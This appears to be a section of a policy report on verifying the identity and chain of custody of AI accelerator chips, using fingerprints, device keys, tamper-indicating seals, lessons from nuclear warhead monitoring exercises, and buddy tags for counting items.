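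Palm and De Volpi also tried to defeat their own method by making gold copies of a scratched surface. The usual measure of image similarity barely distinguished the copies from the originals. In one example it gave 0.919 for two casts of the same original and 0.875 for an original and its copy, where 1 is a perfect match. They added a second measure that compares only the brightest ridges, and the two measures together correctly rejected six of seven comparisons between an original and a copy. But they set the pass marks after seeing these images, so the test might work less well against new forgeries. The laboratory work also takes days, which gives a cheating host time to move things before inspectors return.

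Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used ultrasound to identify items by tiny irregularities beneath the metal's surface. The operator spreads gel on the item and holds a probe against it to record echoes from these irregularities. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (Good, Simpkins and colleagues, 2003) describes a test on five training versions of the B61 bomb, which contained no explosives or nuclear material. Staff at the Pantex plant chose one, covered its label and moved it out of sight of the others. The operator identified it correctly. The probe had to return to the same spot within half a millimeter, so the team built a metal fixture that fitted against the bomb's lifting lugs.

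Good, Tanner and colleagues (2016) describe a later, easier-to-use version in *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification*. They replaced the moving scanner with a handheld probe that takes a reading in under a second, and used it to tell five steel samples apart. They expect the method to work on alloys, ceramics and composites, which would include the glass-fiber board under an accelerator and the metal parts on top of it. The processor is less promising because it is a single crystal of silicon, without the grains that produce echoes in steel. No one appears to have published a test on any of these parts.

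### Deciding whether two readings match

Two readings of the same item are never identical, because the camera moves slightly or the surface picks up dust. Software therefore gives each pair a similarity score, *s*, and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold, *t*. Khalilian, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization-Resolved Device Fingerprinting*, define the two possible errors in the standard way:

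*false-match rate = probability that s ≥ t when the items are different*

*false-rejection rate = probability that s < t when the item is the same*

With a higher threshold, fewer impostors pass but more genuine items fail. The table shows how far apart the scores were in four trials. The particle tag scores are the percentage of image features that matched. The ultrasound scores measure difference, so a lower number means a closer match.

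| Trial | Items | Same item | Different items | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tag, Gonzales and colleagues | 244 tags | 3.28–55.42% | At most 0.46% | None with a threshold between 0.46% and 3.28% |
| Particle tag with handheld reader (2014) | 2 tags | 7.93–35.62% | Near zero | None at 5% |
| Ultrasound, first trial (2003) | 5 bombs | 0.562–0.697 | 0.790–1.023 | 2 of 4 genuine comparisons rejected at 0.6 |
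| Ultrasound, second trial (2003) | 5 bombs | 0.313–0.469 | 0.969–1.071 | None at 0.6 |

In the largest trial, with about 1.2 million comparisons, the lowest genuine scores came from out-of-focus pictures. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014) developed the handheld reader, described in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, to read tags without clamping anything to the item. They called their 5% threshold arbitrary. The same threshold would have rejected the blurriest genuine picture in the 2009 trial, so each new reader needs its own threshold. In the first ultrasound trial, a threshold of 0.75 would have avoided both errors, but the team worked that out afterwards.

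As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent attempts produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Gonzales and colleagues had no false rejections in 1,005 genuine comparisons, so the true rate could have been as high as about 0.3%. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 genuine readings with no rejections. They made many more comparisons to test for false matches, but those were between different ordinary tags, not forgeries.

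This matters because inspectors of chips would take so many readings. Suppose they take 100,000 a year and the false-rejection rate is 1 in 10,000:

*100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 false alarms a year*

A false-alarm rate of 0.3% would produce 300 false alarms in 100,000 readings. Even with only 10 false alarms in a year, if the tags also revealed one real substitution, the inspector would have 11 alarms and no obvious way to tell which one mattered. Fetter and Garwin warned that a host could make this worse by scratching tags on purpose until alarms became routine. Each alarm therefore needs a follow-up procedure that both sides have agreed in advance. For example, the inspector could clean the surface and read it again, try a second reader, and then check another identity, such as the device key. The item should stay under watch until the inspector has resolved the alarm.

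Readings can also fail before software compares anything. Merkle and colleagues made 1,543 attempts to read three tags with a prototype, and 14% failed, mostly because the software could not read the printed label. Every completed reading matched. At that rate, someone would have to repeat 14,000 of every 100,000 readings, which would take time but would not suggest that anyone had cheated.

The label is easy to forge, but it is still useful because it tells the inspector which reference picture to look up. Without it, the software would have to search every record. With a million records and a false-match rate of one in a million, each search would produce one wrong match on average.

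### Options for an accelerator

The table compares five ways to identify an accelerator. The judgments in the last column are extrapolated from the nine requirements, because no published study appears to have tested all five methods on AI chips.

| Identity | What a successful check shows | Needs power? | Who must be trusted at enrollment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The label carries a listed number | No | Manufacturer | Easy to copy or move |
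| Optical fingerprint | This is the surface in the reference picture | No | Whoever took and stored the picture | Wear, and heat sinks that hide the surface |
| Reflective particle tag | The original tag is still in place | No | Whoever applied and photographed it | Heat, limited space |
| Device key | Something that holds the chip's secret replied | Yes | Whoever created and certified the key | A stolen key makes a perfect copy |
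| Physical unclonable function | The enrolled circuit, or something that knows its secret, replied | Yes | Whoever recorded or certified its responses | Sensitive to operating conditions |

Serial numbers are useful for finding a record and for little else, as the relabeled dummy servers in the Supermicro case illustrate.

#### Optical fingerprints

Optical fingerprinting applies the idea behind the Argonne casts to chips, using a camera. *COUNTERFOIL* (Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb, 2020) used inexpensive cameras to record and check the texture of the molded plastic that encases most ordinary chips. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2024) proposed authenticating chips by their microscopic structures, partly because this works even when a chip is switched off or broken.

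Khalilian and colleagues used polarized light, which responds to fine surface structure that an ordinary picture can miss. Recording two directions of polarization lowered the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common, from 3.1% to 0.5%. At 0.5%, an inspector who took 100,000 readings would still get 500 false alarms. All the pictures of each device came from a single session, so the experiment could not show whether a chip remains recognizable after years of use. The method may do better with more readings per chip or a different threshold, but nobody has yet shown that it is accurate enough for routine inspections.

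On an accelerator, access may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. The package usually sits under a heat sink, and no operator will want an inspector to remove the heat sink. The camera could instead photograph an exposed part of the circuit board, but this would identify only the board, and a skilled workshop can unsolder a package and move it to another board.

Other researchers have made particle tags specifically for chips. Supply Chain Connect reports that a group at Purdue University scattered gold nanoparticles in random patterns and trained software to recognize the patterns after abrasion, heating or tearing. This addresses durability more directly than Sandia's missile tag did, although a laboratory test of deliberate damage is different from several years in a server.

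#### Device keys

A chip can use a device key to prove its identity. The factory gives each chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. The number is new each time, so a recorded reply will not pass a later check.

Palm and De Volpi describe a similar idea from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an electronic tag that encrypted a random number with a secret key. The tag's reader held the same key, so anyone who broke into a reader could have imitated the tag. Modern digital signatures avoid this problem because the inspector needs only the public key.

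Leading accelerators already have device keys. Nvidia built them into the H100 and later data center chips for attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself and its software. Cloud customers use the report to check that they are sending confidential data to genuine hardware. Intel's service for checking these reports supports both the H100 and the newer B200 (Intel, 2026). An inspector could therefore use this kind of identity without waiting for new chips, as long as the operator agreed to run the check.

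Agreeing on whom to trust is harder. According to Nvidia's documentation for its switch trays, the units that link equipment in a rack, the company controls a root certificate. This certifies an intermediate certificate at headquarters, which in turn certifies the facilities that issue identities to individual devices. An inspector who accepts a device's certificate is therefore trusting Nvidia and the facility that issued it. That may satisfy a US official enforcing export controls but probably not a Chinese inspector, and an American inspector would have the same doubts about keys issued by Huawei.

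The inspectorate could issue a second certificate after seeing the chip at the factory. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes spare slots for customers' own certificates on BlueField-3, a network processor. Accelerators would need a similar feature. A second certificate would not help if the factory had secretly kept a copy of the chip's private key, so the inspectorate would also want evidence that the chip had generated the key internally.

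Inspectors would need to understand the hardware too. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study of the H100 generation's security system, had to piece together information from many sources because Nvidia had not published full specifications.

#### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives a secret from small manufacturing variations that the factory can't control, such as slight differences in speed between circuits with the same design. The chip measures these differences when it starts, corrects for noise, and turns the result into a key. It does not have to store the key while the power is off, which makes the key harder to extract by taking the chip apart.

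In a physical unclonable function (PUF), "unclonable" refers to the circuit, but a computer can reproduce the secret if someone learns it. A PUF also identifies only the piece of silicon that contains it. MIT News (2015) shows a PUF chip from the company Verayo in the label on a camera box. A buyer who scans the chip learns that the label is genuine, but someone could have put a different camera in the box. To identify an accelerator, designers would have to build the PUF into the processor itself.

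Liu and colleagues point out that electronic PUFs work only in a functioning chip and are sensitive to environmental changes. Device keys also require a functioning chip. Neither method can identify a burned-out accelerator, so a host could claim that a missing chip was among a pile of dead ones. Inspectors need a physical way to identify dead chips.

### Binding chips to a server

An inspector usually sees a closed server or a whole rack, and needs to know which accelerators are inside. A signed parts list can establish this. When workers finish a server, a computer on the assembly line sends a random number to each of its eight accelerators and to the server's own security chip. The computer records the key each chip uses to reply, along with the serial numbers and any optical fingerprints of the boards. The server maker signs the list, and so does an inspector if one is present. The rack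 then gets a similar list of its servers.

Parts of this system already exist. Some server makers supply signed lists of components, called platform certificates. Intel's service can check a server's protected software environment and its Nvidia accelerators in one procedure. Nvidia's switch trays leave the factory with their own attestation keys. No published scheme appears to combine these parts into a custody record for AI chips.

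A joint electronic check shows that the right chips replied, but they could have replied over a network from another building. This is the relay trick in Fetter and Garwin's second requirement. They noted that the trick is easy to prevent when the inspector has direct access to the tag. In a data center, the inspector could disconnect the server from outside networks and repeat the check, which would make a relay much harder to hide.

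Legitimate repairs also break the binding. Suppose one of a server's eight accelerators fails and a technician replaces it. At the next check, seven keys match the list and one doesn't, the same result the inspector would see if someone had stolen the original and substituted another. To tell the two cases apart, the inspector needs a signed repair record that gives the old key, the new key and the date. The inspector should also have evidence that the new part came from declared stock and that the old one is still accounted for. The server then gets a new list, and the old list stays on file.

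The list should record each part separately. If it stored only a single digest of all eight accelerators' keys, replacing one accelerator would change the digest, and the inspector would not know which accelerator was new. The parties also have to decide when a repaired server still counts as the same server. If a technician replaces the main circuit board, the server's own key changes, but all eight accelerators stay in place. Since the accelerators are the controlled items, it makes sense to let them define the server's identity and to treat the other parts as replaceable.

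Repairs would cause far more mismatches than matching errors would. For 100,000 accelerators read once a year, the example above gives 10 false alarms, compared with the roughly 450 replacements estimated earlier. Reliable repair records would therefore save inspectors more work than a better camera would.

Sometimes a check fails even though nobody has replaced the chip. According to an advisory from Nvidia, its technicians can repair some H100-generation chips by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. This changes the measurements in the chip's attestation report, and older versions of Nvidia's software treated the change as a mismatch. Nvidia explained that the failures were not security problems and updated the software. An inspector should therefore record the chip's identity and its condition separately, so that a repaired chip with the right key isn't mistaken for a substitute.

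### If someone extracts a key

Researchers have extracted secret keys from several kinds of hardware designed to protect them, including processors and dedicated security chips. Scher and Thiergart say the main security issue in checking a chip's location remotely is protecting its private key, because anyone with the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

A stolen key is in one way worse than a forged particle tag, because a forged tag is slightly wrong and may score below the threshold, while a copied key gives exactly the right reply every time. Inspectors might notice the same key answering in two places, but a careful smuggler would avoid this by using the real chip offline while a cheap computer with the copied key answered from the declared address.

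The damage depends on how many keys an attacker can get. If extracting each key takes weeks of laboratory work and often destroys the chip, a smuggler has little to gain. A design flaw that exposed the keys of every chip in one generation would be far more serious, as would the theft of a factory's signing key, because the thief could then create valid identities for devices the factory never made. A state could do much more of this laboratory work than a smuggler could, and if it controlled the factory, it might not need to extract keys at all.

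Device keys are still the most practical identity for large numbers of working accelerators, because they are already in the chips and a computer can check thousands of them quickly. But they should not be the only evidence. If inspectors also compare the boards in a random sample of servers with their reference pictures, a cheater would have to defeat two defenses that have little in common.

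## Sealing containers and keeping watch in transit

Between the factory and the data center, inspectors have to rely on the container and its seal. They cannot check a server's device key while the server is crated without power, and nobody will unpack the crate at every stop to photograph the circuit boards.

### What a seal can show

Seals leave evidence of tampering for someone to find later. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) contrasts them with locks, which delay a thief, and burglar alarms, which call the guards. Seals suit freight because guards cannot follow every truck and someone will examine the crate on arrival anyway. Johnston, who ran a team that tested seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, objects to the word "tamper-proof". A good seal is often easy to break but should be hard to repair.

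An intact seal is evidence only that nobody has opened that closure since the inspector sealed it, and even that assumes the seal is the original one. A seal on a crate's lid doesn't show whether someone got in through the back panel or where the crate has been.

A broken seal is also ambiguous, because a forklift, a customs officer or an ordinary thief may have broken it. Johnston cites an estimate by security experts that thieves take 2% of the world's freight, although no official figure exists.

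### The procedure in order

The steps below combine what inspectors did in warhead exercises with Johnston's advice. The details about servers are an extrapolation.

1. The inspector examines the empty container for second openings, loose panels and false walls, and checks that the seal will stick to the surface. In a 2009 exercise that Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described, some seals peeled off painted walls.
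2. Workers load the container while the inspector watches and compares each server with its signed parts list.
3. Someone applies the seal, and the inspector checks that it closed properly. If the host supplied the seal, the inspector first adds a random feature, such as glitter in glue, so that the host cannot replace it with another from the same box.
4. The inspector photographs the seal in place and records its number, the container's number, the time and the witnesses. The inspector keeps this reference, because a host that could change the picture could also change the seal.
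5. The container travels. The carrier has a list of the seals and of the people allowed to break them, but no spare seals.
6. At the destination, the inspector examines the seal before anyone opens the container, compares it with the reference, and looks at the panels and hinges as well. Johnston recommends giving inspectors a genuine seal for side-by-side comparison, which most of them lack.
7. The inspector removes the seal and keeps or destroys the pieces. Johnston found that many companies were careless with used seals, which can supply parts for counterfeits.
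8. If the seal is broken, missing or different from the reference, the container stays where it is while both sides watch it. They photograph the damage and check the contents against the parts list. If everything matches, they record the likely cause and apply a new seal. If something is missing, the last successful check tells them where to start looking.

Before the first shipment leaves, the parties need to agree on how to handle broken seals. If inspectors sealed 12,500 servers, enough to hold 100,000 accelerators, and rough handling broke 1% of the seals, they would have 125 broken seals to explain. Treating each one as a violation would soon exhaust everyone's patience, but accepting "damaged in transit" without opening the box would give a smuggler an easy excuse. Inspectors should also look for patterns, since 20 broken seals from the same warehouse are more suspicious than 20 spread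 across the route.

### Passive loop seals and electronic seals

Many container seals use a loop of cable that passes through the hasp holding the container shut, with both ends going into a small seal body. In the Cobra seal, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used in nuclear inspections, the cable is a bundle of optical fibers. Closing the seal produces a random pattern at the fiber ends, which the inspector photographs. If someone later cuts or replaces the bundle, the next photograph should look different. The seal is passive, meaning it has no power supply and records nothing while in place.

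An active seal monitors the loop continuously or at short intervals. The IAEA makes heavy use of one called the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), according to France and Germany's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. It sends light through a fiber loop and records the date, time and duration of every opening.

| | Passive loop seal | Active electronic seal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Fiber pattern matches the reference or does not | Log of each opening and closing |
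| Power | None | Battery |
| Equipment for checking | Camera and reference picture | Reader and software that both sides trust |
| After a permitted opening | New seal and new picture | Same seal, if a record explains the entry |
| Main drawback | Cannot show when someone opened it | More parts that can fail or be attacked |

The log is most useful when someone has a legitimate reason to open the container. For example, customs officers might report that they had a crate open from 10:40 to 11:15. A single opening in the log at about that time would match their report. If the log also shows a second opening, for nine minutes at 2:30 the next morning, the inspector knows which warehouse or driver to ask about. A passive seal would have revealed only that someone had opened the crate. Neither kind of seal shows what the customs officers did while the crate was open, so someone still has to watch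 them.

### How seals performed under attack

Johnston's team studied 244 seal designs. Half were for high-security uses, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards. The team defeated all of them, meaning it could open each seal and then restore or replace it without detection. The mean attack time was 1.4 minutes and the median was 43 seconds. In an earlier Los Alamos study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, all 79 designs were also defeated.

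Price was a poor guide to security. On average, an extra dollar per seal added 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed to defeat it. Electronic seals were not much better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal had visible signs of tampering.

These figures are about 20 years old, and newer designs may be better. The attackers were specialists, their times leave out planning and practice, and the tests did not measure what share of real tampering inspectors miss. Still, the results show that a seal cannot protect a crate just by delaying an attacker, because the crate may spend days unwatched.

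About 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, and another 30% had more complicated ones. Often the countermeasure was to change how people installed and checked the seal, not the seal itself. Johnston concluded that a modest seal used carefully can be better than a sophisticated one used badly.

Using a seal carefully requires training in that seal's weaknesses, and general expertise in tamper detection is not enough. At a conference, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify which food and drug packages had been tampered with, and the experts did no better than chance.

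Johnston also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret number and erases it the first time the seal is opened. A normal seal instead stores a sign of the break-in, which the intruder has until the next inspection to hide. With the anti-evidence seal, the inspector asks for the number, and an intruder who doesn't know it can't put it back. A guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right if the number is two bytes long, and 1 in 4.3 billion if it is four.

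With this design, headquarters can also require inspectors to report the number as proof of each check. That could help with chip shipments, where warehouse clerks might have to do many routine checks. But the seal still has to detect the opening, and the devices Johnston described were prototypes.

### What the warhead exercises found

Laboratory tests examine only the seal, while exercises also test whether people can apply it correctly when they are wearing protective suits, arguing about access and behind schedule.

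In June 2009, Norway and the United Kingdom followed a mock bomb through several days of dismantlement at a site in Norway. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and British experts played the inspectors, the reverse of their real roles. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. Host staff applied the seals under supervision, after the inspectors had marked each one with a random pattern of glitter. To check a seal, the inspectors flipped between old and new photographs of it on a screen so that any difference would appear to blink, and this worked very well.

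Besides the peeling, seals in awkward corners were hard to photograph, and there were so many seals that applying and checking them took a long time. Vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. Both teams finished with high confidence, even though they had noticed several moments when the host could have diverted material. The inspectors also could not confirm that the object was originally the declared type of weapon.

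The countries tried a less friendly version in December 2010, at a British Atomic Weapons Establishment site. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* explains that the planners told the British hosts to put security first and to be reactive. The hosts let four Norwegian inspectors at a time into the storage building for at most 75 minutes. Changing into protective clothing used up much of that time, because the two sides had not agreed whether the changing area counted as part of the building. Inspectors could not watch any transport or learn what vehicles the hosts would use.

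The hosts also supplied the seals, so the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away to test destructively. The hosts carried the other set, meant for the container, in a clear bag that the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. Both sides lost sight of the seals at times before anyone applied them, which showed that unused seals need their own chain of custody. The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

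The United States and Britain ran a separate exercise in 2010 and 2011. Two fictional countries first negotiated which measuring and custody equipment to use, then negotiated the procedures for using it, and then held the monitoring visit (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*).

Sandia's Chain of Custody Test Bed, in a tunnel and a mock bunker at the Nevada nuclear test site, explored how far instruments could take over the job of watching weapon containers. Staff from several US laboratories fitted monitors to the containers, moved them between the mock facilities and collected the data in one system. In a four-day trial, the system recorded about 4,000 events, according to Sandia Lab News' *Arms control research explores solutions for treaty after New START*. Unexpectedly, clock differences of even tenths of a second made it very hard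 to work out what had happened, so the team added more synchronization. Mock inspectors could then follow the containers and reliably detect "simple" attempts at diversion or tampering.

A follow-on project, End-to-End, was meant to cover the whole route from a warhead's entry into monitoring to its dismantlement. Sandia National Laboratories' *End to End Warhead Monitoring* (2013) set a goal of having the technology ready for field demonstrations by 2016. Sandia later planned a large demonstration for 2018, but no results appear to be public.

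The United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden held the LETTERPRESS exercise in 2017 at RAF Honington, a former weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). In *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, Smartt describes the aim as a realistic, repeatable exercise using stand-in items that revealed no weapon secrets. In *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) call the monitoring result successful and say that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed. The same four countries later held another exercise, at Sandia, with about 40 participants. DSA, Norway's radiation safety authority, says this exercise introduced continuous monitoring of facilities, whereas earlier ones had concentrated on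 single inspections.

The most instructive exercise, NuDiVe 2022, ended in failure. Experts from 11 countries spent five days in April at a research center in Jülich, Germany. They had adhesive seals, five cameras, radiation detectors and an EOSS seal for the container of simulated nuclear material. The written procedure required them to seal that container first, in the room where the dismantlement took place, but they dealt with the other containers first. Then the hosts suggested moving the unsealed container to an equipment room, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader.

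Several things then went wrong. Nobody had searched the equipment room for hidden material. The terminal for checking the EOSS seal had technical problems, and the hosts brought in a backup that the organizers had forgotten to declare as authenticated. One of the room's two cameras froze for a few minutes. Only one inspector was present for at least part of the time. The inspectors concluded that they could not confirm the dismantlement. The hosts replied that an inspector had stood beside the container throughout and that nobody could have removed anything.

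There is no sign that anyone cheated. The doubt was about the minutes before the seal went on, so the seal may have been sound. The evaluators wanted at least two inspectors present at every task, and thought that working cameras could have restored the inspectors' confidence. They also criticized the heavy use of adhesive seals without a plan for where seals were needed. In their own review, France and Germany said that training should have focused on a few steps that nobody can repeat, especially moving and sealing the nuclear material.

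None of these exercises measured how often inspectors would catch a state determined to cheat, because the items were mock-ups and the hosts mostly wanted the procedures to work. Measuring that would take many trials with a team that was trying to cheat. Even if inspectors caught all 20 of 20 attempts, the rule of thumb for matching errors implies that the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. The exercises are better evidence of how custody fails when everyone is honest, and freight companies would probably make many of the same mistakes.

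### Crates, pallets, trucks and racks

No published work appears to apply these sealing methods to accelerators, so what follows is extrapolation. Chips are in some ways easier to seal than warheads. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russian specialists strongly opposed attaching any device to a warhead or its container, so the two sides designed a system of wires that surrounded the container without touching it. A server crate contains no explosives and few secrets, so its owner has less reason to object. Inspectors can also look inside the crate if a seal fails.

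A wooden crate with screws on every side can be opened in many places, whereas a rigid case with one lid may need only one or two seals. *Warhead Monitoring* (Rhoades and DeLand, 2011) lists questions for anyone attaching a monitor to a warhead container, and most apply to crates. They include whether the container needs modification and whether the device will get in the way of handling equipment or the straps that hold the container down during transport. A seal that sticks out where forklifts pass will produce false alarms.

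Pallets are worse because their boundary is plastic wrap, which any warehouse can replace in minutes. It makes more sense to seal the boxes or servers on the pallet and use the pallet only for counting.

A barrier seal, which combines a lock with a seal, can secure a truck's rear doors. It gives no evidence of entry through the walls or floor, which is presumably one reason vehicles caused so much trouble in 2009. Unless the shipper hires the whole truck, it may also carry other customers' goods, and the driver will have to open the doors to deliver them. The truck seal is then only supporting evidence.

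Sealing whole racks instead of individual servers would take fewer than half as many seals, but each broken seal would put 72 accelerators in doubt instead of eight. With eight accelerators per server and one seal per chassis, 100,000 accelerators need 12,500 seals. With 72 accelerators per rack and four seals on each rack's doors and panels, they would need about 5,560 seals across about 1,390 racks. Rack seals are a good choice for shipping a complete rack. In the data center, staff open rack doors to reach cables, so chassis seals should cause fewer interruptions.

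The device keys will reveal a substitution when the operator switches the servers on, so a crate's seal does not have to be the only evidence that the servers inside are the originals. The seal is useful mainly because it can reveal a problem earlier and narrow down where it happened. Earlier detection matters because a server might wait months in a warehouse before anyone installs it.

### One shipment from factory to data center

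Suppose a factory in Taiwan sends 16 servers, containing 128 accelerators, to a data center in Malaysia. The servers are packed four to a crate. Each server has one seal on its chassis, each crate has two, and each truck has one on its doors. Customs officers open one crate on arrival, and all four crates then wait in a warehouse for a week.

| Place | Seals removed | Seals applied | Who witnesses the sealing |
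|---|---|---|---|
| Server factory | None | 16 chassis, 8 crate, 1 truck | Inspector and factory employee |
| Departure airport | 1 truck | None | No resealing; carrier photographs the crate seals |
| Customs on arrival | 2 crate | 2 crate, 1 truck | Inspector and customs officer; driver for the truck |
| Warehouse, arrival | 1 truck | 1 storeroom | Warehouse manager and driver, who send photographs to the inspector |
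| Warehouse, departure | 1 storeroom | 1 truck | Warehouse manager and new driver, who send photographs to the inspector |
| Data center | 1 truck, 8 crate | None | No resealing; inspector and operator check the remaining seals |

The witnesses apply 30 seals and remove 14, which leaves the 16 on the servers. If the final count differs, someone has opened or sealed something without recording it.

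The inspector is present at only three places. The truck and storeroom seals mainly help narrow down when and where a problem occurred, so photographs from two people with different employers are enough for export control. Under a treaty, the driver, the warehouse manager and the customs officer might all answer to the host government. Their signatures would then not be independent of the host, so an inspector would have to attend every resealing or disregard the outer seals.

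Customs is the most delicate stop because officers have the legal power to open a crate and might not wait for an inspector, so the shipper should arrange the examination in advance. The failure in Jülich suggests that the crate should stay in one room from opening to resealing, that two inspectors should be present, and that the new seals and a tested reader should be ready before the officer breaks the old seals.

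If officers open the crate with no inspector there, the chassis seals become the main evidence. Officers usually want to compare labels and quantities with the paperwork, which they can do without opening a server. If all four chassis seals still match their references when checked at the data center, the unwitnessed opening does little harm. If officers did open a server, the inspector should ask the operator to check its eight device keys before installing it with the others.

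The week in the warehouse is simple as long as the crates stay shut. If a reseller splits the order and sends two servers to another customer, someone has to repeat the procedure from the beginning, with new crates, new seals and an inspector watching. A warehouse that opens crates to count its stock causes the same problem. Rhoades and DeLand warned that inventory checks by a warhead's own custodians could break the chain of custody, even though the checks are meant to ensure that nothing is missing.

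### Cameras and trackers on the way

Cameras can cover the periods when a container has no seal. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors pointed them at ceilings and at exits that nobody was supposed to use, because those views revealed no secrets. A chip warehouse could similarly put a camera on the storeroom's only door, which would show how many crates left and roughly how big they were without recording other customers' goods. A second camera should cover the same door in case the first one freezes.

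NuDiVe also tested a way to detect tampering with the footage. Host staff computed a digest of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and inspectors watched them do it. They then read the digest aloud to the inspectors' office. Anyone could later recompute it to check that the file was unchanged. A warehouse could send the inspector a digest every day and hand over the video only if a seal failed.

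Planners of warhead shipments by road have to avoid revealing a weapon's location in real time. Pomper and colleagues suggest recorders that store a vehicle's route without transmitting it, and door seals that log each opening. Inspectors would read the data during a later visit. If the parties agreed, they could add cameras at fixed points along the route and compare all these records with the warhead's own movement record. A host would have to falsify several records consistently to hide a detour.

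Accelerators can travel with ordinary trackers that transmit their location, although a shipper worried about hijacking might prefer to delay the transmissions. A tracker on a crate shows only where the crate is, so the crate also needs a seal as evidence that the servers are still inside.

US authorities reportedly hid trackers in some AI chip shipments for a different purpose. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that investigators wanted to build cases against smugglers and used the trackers only in "select shipments under investigation". According to BusinessDay, US agencies have tracked export-controlled goods such as airplane parts this way for decades. People in the server supply chain said the trackers were usually in the packaging, and *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) adds that some were inside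 the servers. Reuters could not determine how often agencies had used them, and its supply-chain sources did not know who had installed them.

It makes sense for the police to hide their trackers. Reason explains that investigators need a warrant or the company's consent to install one, and that a warrant lets them do it without telling the company. One tracked crate might lead them to a warehouse, a shell company and a buyer. They don't need to track every shipment, and if a smuggler finds one device, the police may lose only that lead.

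Secret trackers are poorly suited to a cooperative agreement, which has to account for every controlled item, not just suspicious ones, using data that both sides accept. In 2009, the hosts took the inspectors' phones and watches and used a metal detector to search for anything else. In NuDiVe, an undeclared backup terminal was enough to cast doubt on a seal, although nobody had meant to hide it. An inspector could not use a secret tracker's data in a dispute without admitting its existence, and a host that found the tracker would have a good reason to stop further inspections. Even an undiscovered tracker could mislead inspectors, because one hidden in the packaging would stay with the packaging if the chips were removed.

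Under a treaty, the parties could use a declared recorder and choose it the way the Norwegian inspectors chose seals in 2010. The host would offer a batch, and the inspector would pick two at random, take one apart and attach the other to the crate. Both sides would have to keep the intact recorder in sight until it was attached. The two sides in 2010 failed to do this with the seals.

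## Counting items with buddy tags

Seals and device keys help an inspector follow particular items. If a treaty capped the number of accelerators a state could hold, the inspector would also need evidence about the total, while visiting only a few sites at a time. Fetter and Garwin imagined finding 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The host might own 120 missiles, or only 50 that it keeps moving. Counting at every site on the same day would establish the total, but it would take many inspectors and show a potential enemy where all the missiles were.

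Tags avoid this problem because one untagged missile is evidence of a violation wherever inspectors find it. In Fetter and Garwin's example, a host puts 100 untagged missiles in an area where it also deploys legal ones. Each inspection covers 1% of the area, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding any given missile in the part they inspect. Four inspections a year would have an 80% chance of finding at least one untagged missile within two years, however many missiles the treaty allowed.

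States may refuse to have anything attached to their weapons, though. Jordan (1991) gave several reasons in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*. Inspectors would need direct access to missiles in silos or sealed canisters. The host might fear that a tag would interfere with the missile or help an enemy target it. A tag fixed to one missile would also let inspectors recognize that missile on later visits, and if it kept appearing at a repair depot, they would learn how reliable it was.

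Jordan's laboratory, Sandia, therefore designed a tag that stays near the item without touching it. Each side receives one of these buddy tags for each item it is allowed to have. The physicist Alexander Glaser compares them to license plates in *Princeton's “Dinky” train helps nuclear arms control researchers* (Princeton University, 2020). The police know how many cars there are from the number of plates issued, and they can stop any car without one. Unlike license plates, buddy tags are not attached to anything, so a host could rush them to whichever site the inspector chose. Each tag contains a motion sensor to show that it was already at the site when the inspector announced the visit.

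### Four phases

Brotz, DeLand and colleagues (2015), in *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements*, divided the life of a buddy tag into four phases, which DeLand and colleagues later worked out in more detail:

1. Each side issues tags to the other. The 2015 plan set the number equal to the treaty limit. The later version used the number of items the host declared, which might start above the limit. The host then distributes the tags so that every site has one for each item.
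2. Between inspections, the host runs its sites as usual. When an item moves to another site, a tag must go with it, but any tag will do. All the tags at a site can sit in one storeroom.
3. The inspector names a site, and the host stops traffic in and out. This pause is called a stand-down. When the inspectors arrive, they check that the tags are genuine, intact and unmoved, and then count both tags and items. They don't touch the items, but they may look into other spaces large enough to hold one.
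4. When the host gives up an item, the two sides destroy a tag together or the host returns it.

*A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the method with a host that declares 50 warheads but keeps 60 across two sites. At least one site will have too few tags, however the host divides its 50. In another scenario, an honest host has moved some warheads to a third site that the inspectors didn't know about, perhaps for maintenance. Without tags this would look suspicious, but the matching tags show that the warheads are among the permitted 50.

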